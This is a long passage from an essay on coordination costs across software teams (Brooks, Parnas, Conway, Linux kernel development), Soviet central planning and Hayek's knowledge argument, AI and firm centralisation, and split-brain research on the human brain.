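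For the programming itself, Brooks recommends a "surgical team", an idea he takes from Harlan Mills. One chief programmer, the surgeon, designs, writes and tests the program. A copilot knows all the code and argues about the design but doesn't make the decisions. Eight others support them, including an editor, a tester and an expert on the programming language. Two equal partners who split the program would have to negotiate over matters such as whose part gets a piece of memory, which the surgeon can decide alone. On a project with 200 people in such teams, only the 20 surgeons have to agree on the design, so there are 190 pairs to coordinate instead of 19,900.

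This arrangement also reduces a kind of agency problem that hurt OS/360. Its managers limited how much main memory each program could use, but forgot to limit how often it could read from disk. Programmers who went over their memory limit split their programs into pieces and had each piece loaded from disk when it was needed. They met their own targets but made the whole system disastrously slow. Someone responsible for both memory and speed would have had less reason to improve one by worsening the other.

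Brooks reports only one small trial of the surgical team, which went very well. He also explains why a single small team could not have built OS/360. Suppose its ten members were seven times as productive as ordinary programmers, and that needing less communication made them seven times more productive again. They would still need about ten years to do 5,000 person-years of work, and the product might be obsolete by then. A machine might work much faster than ten excellent programmers, but it would then solve this problem through its speed rather than through being a single mind.

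Large programs are also hard for a programmer working alone. Brooks cites measurements in which single programmers took an average of 178 hours to write and debug programs of about 3,200 words, but less than a quarter as long for a program half that size. He warns that the figures are not strictly comparable, but takes them as a sign that effort grows faster than size even when the only communication is "that of a man with his memories". Some of the effort that large teams seem to spend on coordination may therefore come from making a large program fit together, which a single mind would also have to do.

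### What each part needs to know

The managers of OS/360 tried to give everyone the same information. Every programmer had a copy of the project workbook, which contained all the specifications and memos. Within six months it was about five feet thick, and Brooks recalls that the changes averaged 150 pages a day. Filing them took up a significant part of the working day until the project switched to microfiche, small sheets of film that each hold many pages. This saved a million dollars, but people no longer had to look at the changed pages, as they had when filing them by hand. Cheaper delivery didn't give anyone more time to read, and a machine whose parts could send each other everything would likewise need computing power to process what they received.

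David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Carnegie-Mellon University, proposed the opposite approach, now called information hiding. He thought programmers worked best when they could not see the inside of other people's parts of the program. Each part, or module, keeps its own data, and the rest of the program uses it through a fixed set of operations. A module for customers' addresses, for instance, might have only two operations, "add an address" and "find an address". Its programmer can later change how it stores the addresses without telling anyone, because no other part of the program depends on how they are stored.

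In 1975 Brooks called reliance on Parnas's method, information hiding, "a recipe for disaster", because it needs perfect interfaces (descriptions of what each module does for the others). In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) wrote that "Parnas was right, and I was wrong", and that information hiding was the only way to raise the level of software design.

Brooks's original worry was still reasonable. One of his examples is a programmer who makes an operation slower because application programs will rarely use it, while a colleague is designing a major part of the system that depends on its speed. Neither would learn of the conflict from an interface that describes only what the operation does. Something similar happened when IBM made the System/360 imitate an older computer, the 1401. The engineers found that customers' programs relied on 30 side effects of supposedly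 invalid operations, and had to reproduce them. In 1995 Brooks still thought that hiding details could cause bugs, but he valued the method because it makes a program easier to change.

In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway proposed that organisations design systems whose structure copies their own lines of communication, an idea now known as Conway's law. If three teams build a program, it will probably have three main modules, whether or not three is the best number. This can be useful, since people who need to talk often will already be on the same team, but it also tends to carry a company's organisational flaws into its product.

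Brooks reports figures from John Harr, a programming manager at Bell Telephone Laboratories, that fit this pattern. They cover four programs for a telephone switching system.

| Program | Programmers | Program units | Length in words | Words per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 83 | 50 | 52,000 | 515 |
| Maintenance | 60 | 36 | 51,000 | 630 |
| Compiler | 9 | 13 | 38,000 | 2,230 |
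| Data assembler | 13 | 15 | 25,000 | 2,270 |

The larger groups divided their programs into more units, and each person wrote much less. Brooks says he can't be sure whether these programs had more units because more people were working on them, as Conway's law would suggest, or needed more people because they were more complicated. Four programs are too few to tell.

### Tests on open-source projects

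Later researchers had far more data, because open-source projects, which let outsiders read and improve their code, keep a public record of every change. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) studied 201 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, with more than 100,000 developers and over three million changes. They chose projects ranging from two developers to more than a thousand. For each 42-week period of a project's history, they measured output per person in eight ways, such as the number of changes and the amount of code altered.

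Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, a team twice as large produced 22 to 30% less per person, so its total output was 40 to 56% higher. The loss per person is substantial, but far smaller than in the 1% model, where doubling a group from 50 to 100 people cuts its output by 96%.

The same data help to explain the difference. Developers in larger teams edited the code of more colleagues, but only up to a team size of about 50. Beyond that, the number stayed roughly the same, so the model's assumption that everyone deals with everyone else was wrong for these projects. Gote and colleagues also found that output was lower in teams whose members made a larger share of their edits to other people's code, as Parnas might have expected.

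*Oops!... I did it again* (2025), which returns to this study, summarises it as concluding that Brooks's law applies to collaborative software development. The data don't quite support that, because they compare large and small teams, while the law is about adding people to a late project. The researchers also counted everyone who contributed code during a period as a member of the team. If a hundred strangers each fix one typo, the average output falls even if they take up nobody else's time.

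*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing for "superlinear production", in which output grows faster than the number of contributors. Gote and colleagues suggest that such findings may come from samples full of small teams. As a small team grows, its members work with more colleagues, and teams with more of these connections tend to produce more per person. If a study doesn't account for the connections, their effect can look like a benefit of size. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is all observational, and successful projects may attract both more contributors and more collaboration.

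The way a team divides its work may matter as much as its size. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a finding that productivity is higher when a few developers do most of the work and incorporate occasional contributions from the rest. It compares this arrangement to Brooks's surgical team.

### The Linux kernel

Gote and colleagues had to leave out the Linux kernel because of problems with its data. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which Linus Torvalds began as a hobby in 1991. According to Linux Magazine's *Kernel Statistics*, 389 developers worked on version 2.6.11 and 1,150 on version 2.6.30, about four years later. Version 7.3, released on 18 October 2026, had 3,021 contributors, 807 of them for the first time (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*).

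Those 3,021 people form about 4.6 million pairs, so hardly any can have talked. Yet a new version of Linux comes out every eight to nine weeks (Carter and Hermansen, 2026, *Celebrating 35 Years of Linux*). This schedule is easier to keep than IBM's was, because work that isn't ready can wait for the next version, while IBM had promised customers a particular system. Still, a project this size could not work if everyone had to coordinate with everyone else.

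The contributors also do not all have the same aims. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 2,141 developers and 227 known employers behind version 6.19, released in February, including rival chipmakers such as Intel and AMD. Decisions are much more concentrated than authorship. Developers send their changes to maintainers, who look after particular parts of the kernel and approve work before it reaches Torvalds. The most active author wrote only 3.2% of the changes, but Corbet's figures show that 20 people gave about 47% of the approvals for other people's work. Linux therefore combines Parnas's modules with something like Brooks's small group of designers.

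Between versions 6.19 and 7.3, the number of developers rose by 41% and the number of changes by 31%, to 18,765. Version 7.4 is set to be larger still. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) quotes a count of 19,671 changes in the period when Torvalds accepts new work. AI tools are responsible for some of the increase, but Torvalds has said they may not be the only cause. Rudra's *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge* (2026) mentions another possible cause, that developers expect 7.4 to receive long-term support.

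More people and more AI tools can write changes at the same time, but a maintainer still has to decide whether each change fits. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains Linux's networking code, approved more of other people's changes in version 6.19 than anyone else. For version 7.3, Vaughan-Nichols reports, networking took in 632 fixes and 648 changes for the next release, and Kicinski estimated that a third to a half of those 648 were minor, AI-driven changes. "We are completely overwhelmed, of course," he wrote. He and his fellow maintainers already use several AI models to help with reviews, but he cautioned that the models "can only do so much".

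## Soviet central planning and the knowledge a centre lacks

For about sixty years, the Soviet government tried to decide what a whole country would produce and who would receive it. It made the big decisions centrally, but the people who carried them out had their own aims and knew things that planners in Moscow didn't. Planning was not a complete failure, since the economy grew, survived the German invasion and built nuclear and aerospace industries. Economists have argued for a century about why it didn't do better, and some of the causes they propose would affect a machine doing the planning just as much.

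### How Gosplan planned

Gosplan, the State Planning Commission, dates from 1921. Its basic tool was the material balance, a table that compared the expected supply of one good with its expected uses. When the uses exceeded the supply, planners had to raise production or cut somebody's share, and each correction upset other balances. Suppose planners want more tractors, which need 2,000 extra tonnes of steel. The steelworks need 2,000 tonnes of coal to make it, and the mines need 100 tonnes of steel to dig the coal. That steel needs another 100 tonnes of coal, which needs another 5 tonnes of steel, and so on. The total is about 2,105 tonnes of steel, but planners have to trace a similar chain for every good the change affects.

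Soviet planners never came close to tracking every good in the economy. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005), a review of research from the Stalin-era archives, reports that Gosplan's most comprehensive balances in the early 1930s covered 30 raw materials, eight energy sources and four types of machinery. Coverage grew later, but Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) puts it at fewer than 30,000 goods out of 12 million. Planners left out the rest or grouped them together, so a balance for men's footwear could show enough supply while the country ran short of work boots. Output targets caused similar trouble. When planners set the plate glass target in square metres, factories made the glass too thin.

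The archives also show that Gosplan had much less power than Western textbooks had described. Stalin didn't want balances that limited his choices, and after a purge that began in 1929 the agency avoided responsibility where it could. It drew up very general plans and left the ministries to settle which factory would make what for whom. The ministries bargained with it by proposing modest targets while quietly giving their own factories tougher ones, sending in their proposals at the last minute, and withholding figures on grounds of national security. Almost any superior could then change the plan. Researchers who searched the ministries' archives found only one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939.

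Officials therefore handed out supplies largely by habit and guesswork. One explained that his office gave 100 units to one branch and 90 to another, then did the reverse the next quarter to see what happened. The minister of heavy industry once asked how factories had fulfilled 100% of their production programmes with 50% of the supplies they had requested. An official replied that, according to the reports, they had fulfilled 102% with only 40% of the supplies. He had suspected that the factories were using leftover stocks, so he checked the previous year's figures and found that they had fulfilled 103%, again with 40% of the supplies.

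If 40% of what they requested really was enough, the factories had asked for two and a half times what they needed. But some may have made up the difference through unofficial trades, which were common. The officials couldn't tell whether a factory had padded its request or bartered for the rest.

### Why managers hid what they could do

Factory directors had good reasons to overstate the inputs they needed and understate what they could produce. Research from the 1950s, cited in Harrison's *Forging Success* (2010), found that a director whose monthly output fell 1% short of the plan lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50% of basic salary. According to the encyclopedia entry *Material Balances*, the standard precaution was to over-order inputs and under-report capacity while Gosplan was still preparing the plan.

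Doing well was also risky, because planners set next year's target by adding a bit to this year's output. Russians called this planning "from the achieved level", and economists call the resulting problem the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analysed it as a trade-off between higher rewards now and harder targets later.

Suppose a factory can make 110 machines a year and has a target of 100. Its director gets 1,000 roubles for meeting the target and 20 more for each extra machine, and the next target is always this year's output plus three. If the factory makes 110 machines every year, the director earns 1,200 roubles in the first year. The target then rises to 113, which the factory can't reach, so the director earns nothing for the next three years. A director who only just meets each target makes 100, 103, 106 and 109 machines over the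 four years and earns 4,000 roubles. The country gets 22 fewer machines, and the planners don't find out that the factory could have made them.

Rising targets don't always have this effect. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study based on annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found strong evidence that targets went up after a good year. But managers saw their new targets as easier to reach. Their superiors seem to have let them keep some of the benefit of the good year. A Soviet director had little reason to expect such restraint, because anyone higher up could rewrite the plan.

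Managers sometimes overstated their output instead. In December 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, launched a campaign to match American meat consumption by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. The province of Riazan made ambitious promises, and other provinces did the same. Harrison describes how the provinces slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses, counted the same meat repeatedly as it moved between them, and reported future deliveries as if they had already happened. The scandal broke in January 1961, after the promised meat failed to reach people's tables.

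### Hayek's objection

Even if every director had told the truth, Gosplan would still have lacked much of the information it needed, and it could not have calculated the best plan from the information it had. People often confuse these two problems with misreporting, partly because all three lead to the same shortages.

The argument over central planning, known as the socialist calculation debate, began before Gosplan existed. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership, factories and machines would have no real market prices, so planners couldn't tell which uses were worth the cost. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) recounts how Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself. Lange thought the board could find them by trial and error, raising the price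 of whatever ran short and lowering the price of whatever piled up.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) objected that the facts about an economy are never "given" to a single mind. A board of experts might gather the best scientific knowledge, but a lot of useful knowledge is what economists call local knowledge, which concerns particular times and places. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Such knowledge may be useful only for a day, and statistics can't convey it because statisticians ignore small differences in location and quality that a particular decision may depend on.

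Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide. That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supplied this knowledge. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, its price rises, and its users buy less of it or switch to substitutes, which become more expensive in turn. Tens of thousands of people adjust in roughly the right direction, and hardly any of them need to know why tin became scarce. Soviet planners gave up this signal. When a good ran short, they generally left its price alone and cut supplies to low-priority sectors, mostly those that served consumers.

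Hayek also argued that even a single mind with all the data for a small economy would not work through every connection again each time something changed. It would have to give each resource a number showing how valuable it was for all the mind's purposes, and then consult those numbers. A machine that ran an economy would probably need internal prices too, though it wouldn't need money or owners.

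### Planning by computer

Lange later suggested that electronic computers could do the market's work faster. In the Soviet Union, the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums. A planner can use it to work out, for example, how many towels and sheets to make from a fixed amount of cotton and machine time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention several writers who see today's giant corporations as evidence that large-scale planning has become possible, including Fredric Jameson in his essay "Walmart as Utopia".

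Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how much computing the job would take. For a problem with *n* quantities to choose, *m* constraints and a permitted error of *ε*, the best guarantee he could find on the number of steps was proportional to

$$(m+n)^{3/2}\, n^2 \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables, *n*, the work grows as *n* to the power 3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. The Soviet economy had about 12 million products in 1983. In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a plan must also account for location and transport, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With only 1,000 locations there are 12 billion variables,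 and even if the smaller problem took one second, one plan would take about a thousand years.

Accepting a rougher plan hardly reduces the computation, because the permitted error enters the formula only through a logarithm. Calculating only the prices and letting factories do the rest doesn't help either, since Shalizi knew of no way to find the best prices that was easier than finding the best plan. Fixed costs make the problem harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway even if the plane is nearly empty, and no general method solves large problems of this kind efficiently.

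The thousand-year estimate is less certain than the reasoning behind it. The formula gives an upper limit on the computing time for any problem of a given size, and real economies may have some structure that makes the problem easier. Shalizi doubted this because nearly everything competes for the same labour. He also assumed a desktop computer; one a million times as powerful would finish in about nine hours if the work divided perfectly among its processors. The steep growth in computing time is harder to overcome, because a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about seven times as many variables in the same time.

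The Soviet Union never really tested planning of this kind. Kushnirsky spent almost 14 years at a research institute attached to Gosplan, where he led a team that built economic models. In *Soviet Planning* (1982), he wrote that the authorities never put modelling results directly into a plan, although they could take them into account. Collecting usable data was also hard. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post on the history of these methods, quotes a researcher who complained that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% modelling.

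### What a single mind would escape

Misreporting is the clearest candidate for a problem that a single mind would avoid. If the factory that could make 110 machines were part of a mind with one set of aims, it would have no reason to hide the last few, and the mind would get all 440 over four years. It would also save the effort of catching liars. Soviet prosecutors charged 249 people with plan fraud between October 1946 and January 1947, and the courts convicted 242 of them. Shalizi points out that planners can use statistical methods to cope with random errors in their data, but not with people who lie.

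Gregory and Harrison found that fear of blame also led Stalin's subordinates to pass even trivial decisions up to him, since he couldn't punish them for choices they hadn't made. In 1934 he spent 1,700 hours in official meetings, the equivalent of more than 200 eight-hour days. These are agency problems, which a single mind should avoid as long as its parts share its aims. But a designer who rewarded each part for meeting its own target could bring back the ratchet, much as separate memory limits encouraged IBM's programmers to make OS/360 slower.

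A machine mind would solve only part of the local knowledge problem. It could send its centre raw observations instead of statistics, and it could copy skills that people can't put into words. But more detail means more variables, so better communication would turn part of Hayek's problem into a computing problem. Ten times as many locations in Shalizi's example would require about 3,000 times as much computation, and the answer would arrive long after the half-empty steamer had sailed.

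A single mind would have the same computing problem as Gosplan, but with better hardware. It could divide the economy into pieces and plan each one separately, ignoring most of the links between them. Shalizi observes that each processor would then be "something very much like a firm". The processors would need prices or some other brief signal to coordinate their plans. Unlike real firms, they wouldn't try to cheat one another, but some of their decisions would still conflict.

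We can't tell from Soviet history how large each of the three losses was, because they occurred together. But Gregory and Harrison conclude that most illegal diversion of supplies helped factories fulfil the plan rather than enriching their managers. Plans contained so many mistakes that even a loyal manager had to break the rules, which suggests that a good deal of waste would have remained even if every manager had been perfectly loyal.

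Leaving decisions to the people on the spot was not enough either. At the end of 1932, Sergo Ordzhonikidze, the minister of heavy industry, cancelled the central plans for supplying equipment to the iron, steel, coal and oil industries and told suppliers and buyers to make their own arrangements. Buyers placed hugely inflated orders, and suppliers had no instructions on whom to refuse. The factories had local knowledge, but they had no reliable prices and no budgets that forced them to choose.

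### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a model of ownership to ask how AI might change the balance. The model has two local managers and a headquarters, such as two café managers and their chain. The three first decide who will own the cafés and their equipment. Each then chooses how much effort to put into work such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. No contract can specify this effort, so the reward for it depends on how they divide the proceeds afterwards. They divide them using the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over every order in which the three could have joined the business. The managers can't form a partnership without headquarters.

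The coordination multiplier, *λ*, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters controls both cafés instead of one. Local autonomy, *α*, is the share of that effort's value that a manager who owns her café could get without headquarters. Because she could still get that share if negotiations failed, owning the café gives her more reason to make the effort.

Suppose an extra day's work is worth £60 when a manager and headquarters run one café together. If autonomy is 0.2, it is worth £12 to the manager on her own. The Shapley value gives a weight of one-sixth to her partnership with headquarters and one-half to working alone. (The remaining third, for all three together, is the same whoever owns the cafés.) As an owner, she gets £10 from the partnership and £6 from her fallback, or £16. If headquarters owns both cafés, she has no fallback, but the £10 becomes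 £10 times *λ*. That is more than £16 if the multiplier is above 1.6. In general, centralised ownership is sure to produce more if

$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

It can also win below this threshold, because owning the cafés always gives headquarters a stronger reason to invest.

The result changes if managers can't pass on what they know. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, when it works with one manager, the other café is useless without its own manager's knowledge. The multiplier no longer helps, so the manager gets £10 under central ownership and £16 under local ownership. Local ownership is then better, however valuable coordination would have been.

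Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's argument, but it depends on motivation as well as knowledge. The manager needs to own the café because otherwise she would put in less effort. The parts of a single mind wouldn't need ownership to motivate them, so local autonomy wouldn't raise the threshold. Any multiplier above 1 would favour the centre, provided the centre could receive the knowledge and use it.

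A larger version of the model deals with the centre's capacity. If there are *N* cafés and headquarters can coordinate only *K* of them, and all the managers are alike, centralised ownership is sure to win if

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With 100 cafés and autonomy of 0.2, a headquarters needs a multiplier of about 1.2 if it can handle all of them, and about 12 if it can handle only ten. An overloaded centre therefore needs much larger gains from coordination before the model guarantees that it will do better.

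### Why AI might favour the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make knowledge easier to transfer and to let a centre process more of it. AI systems can turn paper records into searchable data, learn unwritten skills from recordings of experienced workers and find patterns that no person would notice. Hayek's shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn such things from its sales data.

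Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's early evidence comes from retailing. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. Across American retailing, the four largest firms' share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite studies in which firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger.

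This evidence fits their prediction but is a weak test of it. Most of the changes began decades before modern AI, and a large company can still leave many decisions to its branches. The Mrs. Fields system is better evidence than the market shares because it took decisions away from store managers. But it dealt with a small range of biscuits, which is far easier than planning 12 million products.

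Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that some forces would still favour local decisions. People remain better at some physical tasks and at reading each other's expressions. AI systems trained on past data can fail in rare situations. Messages take time to travel, so a local controller can react sooner when milliseconds matter. Nobody can write a contract that covers every contingency, even for machines. Privacy and competition laws may limit how much one company can control, and people may want a human judge or doctor even if a machine would do as well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think such cases will make up a shrinking share of the economy if AI and communications keep improving.

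In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replied that the same model could support the opposite conclusion. Headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to market a product or manage suppliers, while a franchise manual already spells out much of what local managers do. If AI lets the café owner forecast demand and manage stock as well as the chain can, she may not need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also flow outwards from the centre, but think the centre will keep its advantage where the parts of a business depend heavily on each other. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with their leap from a model of firms to conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

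### Knowledge that comes from acting

Followers of Hayek make a more basic objection, that a lot of knowledge doesn't exist until someone acts. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, argues that economists often confuse knowledge with information, and that market outcomes emerge from people's choices and actions. Hayek made part of this point in his 1945 essay, where he noted that firms with the same equipment can have very different costs, and that managers in a competitive industry have to struggle constantly to keep theirs down. Nobody can send a factory's lowest possible cost to the centre, because nobody knows it until someone has tried to reach it. Hayek later called competition a discovery procedure.

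In *Would AI-enabled communism work*, published in the Khaleej Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu considers Hayek's view that the most important knowledge can't enter into statistics. If so, even an all-powerful language model couldn't deal with it. But Acemoglu doubts that markets will keep information decentralised when a few large companies lead the development of AI.

The objection works well against a planner who only collects data, but less well against a mind that can experiment. A machine that ran a chain of bakeries could try a different loaf in each one and compare the sales, though it would have to wait for customers to eat the bread, however fast it could think. In a market, a baker with an unpopular idea can try it without convincing anyone except a lender. A single mind would also have to set aside resources for ideas it thought were wrong, as the World chess team might have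 done with the drawing move that only one coach recommended.

An essay from the Cosmos Institute argues that AI won't fix central planning. One reader reasonably commented that its arguments explain why a totally planned economy is unlikely, but don't rule out one far more centralised than today's. The reader added that neither the human body nor an ant colony is centrally planned.

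## The human brain as a distributed system

The human brain is the standard example of a single mind. Its cells have nearly identical genes and live or die together, so their interests don't conflict. But the brain is also a network of about 86 billion neurons, each of which reacts only to the signals that reach it. If the brain still loses effort to coordination, then shared interests are not enough to make a mind efficient.

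### Fibres and speech

The left and right hemispheres communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a band of about 200 million nerve fibres. People communicate with each other through narrower channels, such as speech. *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found, from recordings of people reading aloud in 17 languages, that speech conveys about 39 bits per second on average. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Japanese speakers produce more syllables per second than Vietnamese speakers, but each syllable conveys less information, so the overall rates are similar.

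The contrast between the 200 million fibres linking the hemispheres and the 39 bits per second of speech is good physical support for Yudkowsky's claim that brains are far better connected inside than to each other. How much better is unknown, because nobody knows the right assumptions for converting a number of fibres into a data rate. If each fibre fired once a second and each firing conveyed one bit, the hemispheres would exchange 200 million bits per second, about five million times the rate of speech. If 99.9% of those bits merely repeated what other fibres conveyed, the ratio would fall to about 5,000.

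The figure for speech is also hard to interpret because it measures how unpredictable the syllables are, not how much the listener learns. "The bridge is closed" takes less than a second to say and can change a driver's route, because the driver already knows the town.

A brain also narrows its flow of information before it acts. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the human senses take in about a billion bits per second, while activities such as typing express only about ten. Their rates are lower than Coupé's because they allow for how predictable whole passages of text are. Much of the brain's work happens in parallel, but a person can usually give full attention to only one demanding task at a time, regardless of how many fibres join the hemispheres.

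### Why a larger brain has to specialise

Brooks's formula for counting pairs of programmers also applies to neurons. The brain's 86 billion neurons form about 3.7 × 10²¹ pairs. With roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, a brain can directly connect at most one pair in 37 million.

Even these sparse connections take up a lot of room. Grey matter contains most of the cortex's cell bodies and local connections, and white matter contains its long-distance fibres. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000) compared mammals of very different sizes in *A Universal Scaling Law between Gray Matter and White Matter of Cerebral Cortex* and found that white matter volume grows as grey matter volume to the power 1.23, so a mammal with twice as much grey matter has about 2.3 times as much white matter.

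Longer fibres also mean longer delays. If a fibre has length *L* and signals travel along it at speed *v*, the delay is

$$t = \frac{L}{v}$$

A signal that travels 12 centimetres at 5 metres per second takes 24 milliseconds. Someone who reacts to an event in a fifth of a second would have time for only about four round trips. In fibres with an insulating sheath, speed rises roughly in proportion to thickness, so halving the delay takes a fibre twice as thick, which fills four times the space.

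Ringo, Doty and colleagues (1994), in *Time Is of the Essence*, suggested that the hemispheres specialise because signals take so long to pass between them. They estimated that a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to cross an average fibre of the human corpus callosum. A task that needs many quick exchanges is therefore better done within one hemisphere, as speech is in most people.

Later comparisons partly support them. Caminiti and colleagues (2009) compared these fibres in macaques, chimpanzees and humans and found them only slightly thicker in the larger brains, so the expected delay roughly doubled from macaque to human. Karolis and colleagues (2019) found that the more one-sided regions of the human brain tend to have weaker connections through the corpus callosum. But hemispheres that had specialised for some other reason would also need fewer connections. Fish and honeybees,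 whose brains are tiny, also favour one side for some tasks, so delay can't be the whole explanation.

The hemispheres of a healthy brain remain surprisingly independent, according to a review by Brincat and Miller (2025), *Cognitive independence and interactions between cerebral hemispheres*. Each hemisphere mainly processes the opposite half of the visual field. People can remember the positions of more objects when the objects are split between the two halves than when they are all in one. In monkeys, the strength of attention in one hemisphere's visual cortex varied from moment to moment without any matching change in the other's.

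When an object that someone is watching moves from left to right, one hemisphere of the brain has to pass information about it to the other. If the object's path is predictable, activity in the receiving hemisphere rises before the object crosses, and activity in the sending hemisphere continues afterwards. Both hemispheres can represent the object at once for a second or more. Brincat and Miller compare this to the way modern mobile phone masts pass on a call without dropping it. The overlap protects the information, but people still tend to judge the object's position a little less accurately after it crosses. The cause may be the thin, slow fibres between the areas involved, or the effort of representing the object twice. Either way, coordination between the hemispheres reduces accuracy even though they have no conflicting interests.

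The disadvantage doesn't reliably appear when people judge an object's colour or shape, and signals for moving each arm are about equally strong in both hemispheres.

### What happens when surgeons cut the connection

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. In the early 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began testing these "split-brain" patients at the California Institute of Technology. They briefly showed a picture on one side while the patient looked straight ahead, so only the opposite hemisphere received it. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, and the right hemisphere controls the left hand.

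*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic results from split-brain patients. Patients could name an object that appeared on the right. When it appeared on the left, they often said they had seen nothing, but could still pick out the object with their left hand. After the word "Texas" appeared on the left, a patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand and couldn't explain why. In another test, a digit appeared on the left, and Joe guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him, until he said the right number.

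Sperry and Gazzaniga concluded that each hemisphere had its own conscious experience. Yet most patients behaved normally in daily life and said they felt unchanged. In rare cases a patient's hands have worked against each other. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* gives the example of someone whose hand reaches for a different garment from the one they want to wear. Such patients complain of a disobedient hand but don't report a second person inside them.

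Yair Pinto of the University of Amsterdam and colleagues reopened the argument in 2017 with *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*. They tested two split-brain patients who, consistent with the textbook account, could not compare pictures on the left with pictures on the right. But the patients could report where a stimulus was, and often what it was, anywhere in the visual field, and they did so equally well aloud, with the left hand or with the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery had divided each patient's perception but not their consciousness.

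Gazzaniga disagreed. In *Unifying control over the body* (2018), he, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues proposed that patients had learned to pass information between their hemispheres through cross-cueing, which uses signals such as tiny movements of the eyes or face. One earlier patient, LB, could name any digit from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took longer for larger digits. He said he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". Some signals may also cross through deeper parts of the brain that surgeons leave intact, and either hemisphere may be able to guide simple pointing with either hand.

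Cross-cueing can make two separate processes look like one. A patient who received "arrow" in one hemisphere and "bow" in the other drew a bow and arrow, as though he had combined the words. But when the words were "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, and never drew the food.

The separation even seemed to help in one respect. Split-brain patients found a target roughly twice as fast when half the objects were on each side as when all were on one side. People with intact brains gained nothing from dividing the display in that experiment, though Pinto and colleagues point out that they have benefited in others. This suggests that sharing one focus of attention can limit how much an intact brain does in parallel, but it doesn't mean that the patients searched faster than everyone else.

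*Visual integration across fixation*, a later paper by Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), shows how hard the dispute is to settle. A patient, DDC, saw two shapes for 0.12 seconds and said whether they matched. With one shape on each side, he did no better than chance but seemed unaware of this, as he was highly confident on 52% of these trials, compared with 21% when both shapes were on the same side.

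The researchers then showed DDC a square or a circle, followed by a question mark or an X. After a question mark he had to name the earlier shape, and after an X he had to choose "X". When the symbols were on opposite sides, he was right 81% of the time, or 69% if only question marks count. This result is too weak to establish Pinto and colleagues' conclusion that automatic processing was split but deliberate, conscious thought was still unified. Someone who knew only that a question mark had appeared could get half those trials right by guessing between the square and the circle. DDC also needed to transfer only one bit, either "square or circle?" or "question mark or X?". Pinto and colleagues say that cross-cueing could probably transfer about one bit, although they think it unlikely here because patients don't report using such tricks.

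Researchers from both camps wrote the 2020 review together and agreed that the evidence can't yet show whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two. They proposed asking a patient to choose freely among several options by imagining something, and using a brain scanner to read a choice from each hemisphere. If the choices regularly differed, the case for a single conscious agent would be much weaker.

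### One centimetre of fibres

In 2025 the focus shifted from consciousness to how much connection a brain needs. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three patients with a completely cut corpus callosum and one, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. BT's surgeon had planned to cut all of it but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested, according to UC Santa Barbara.

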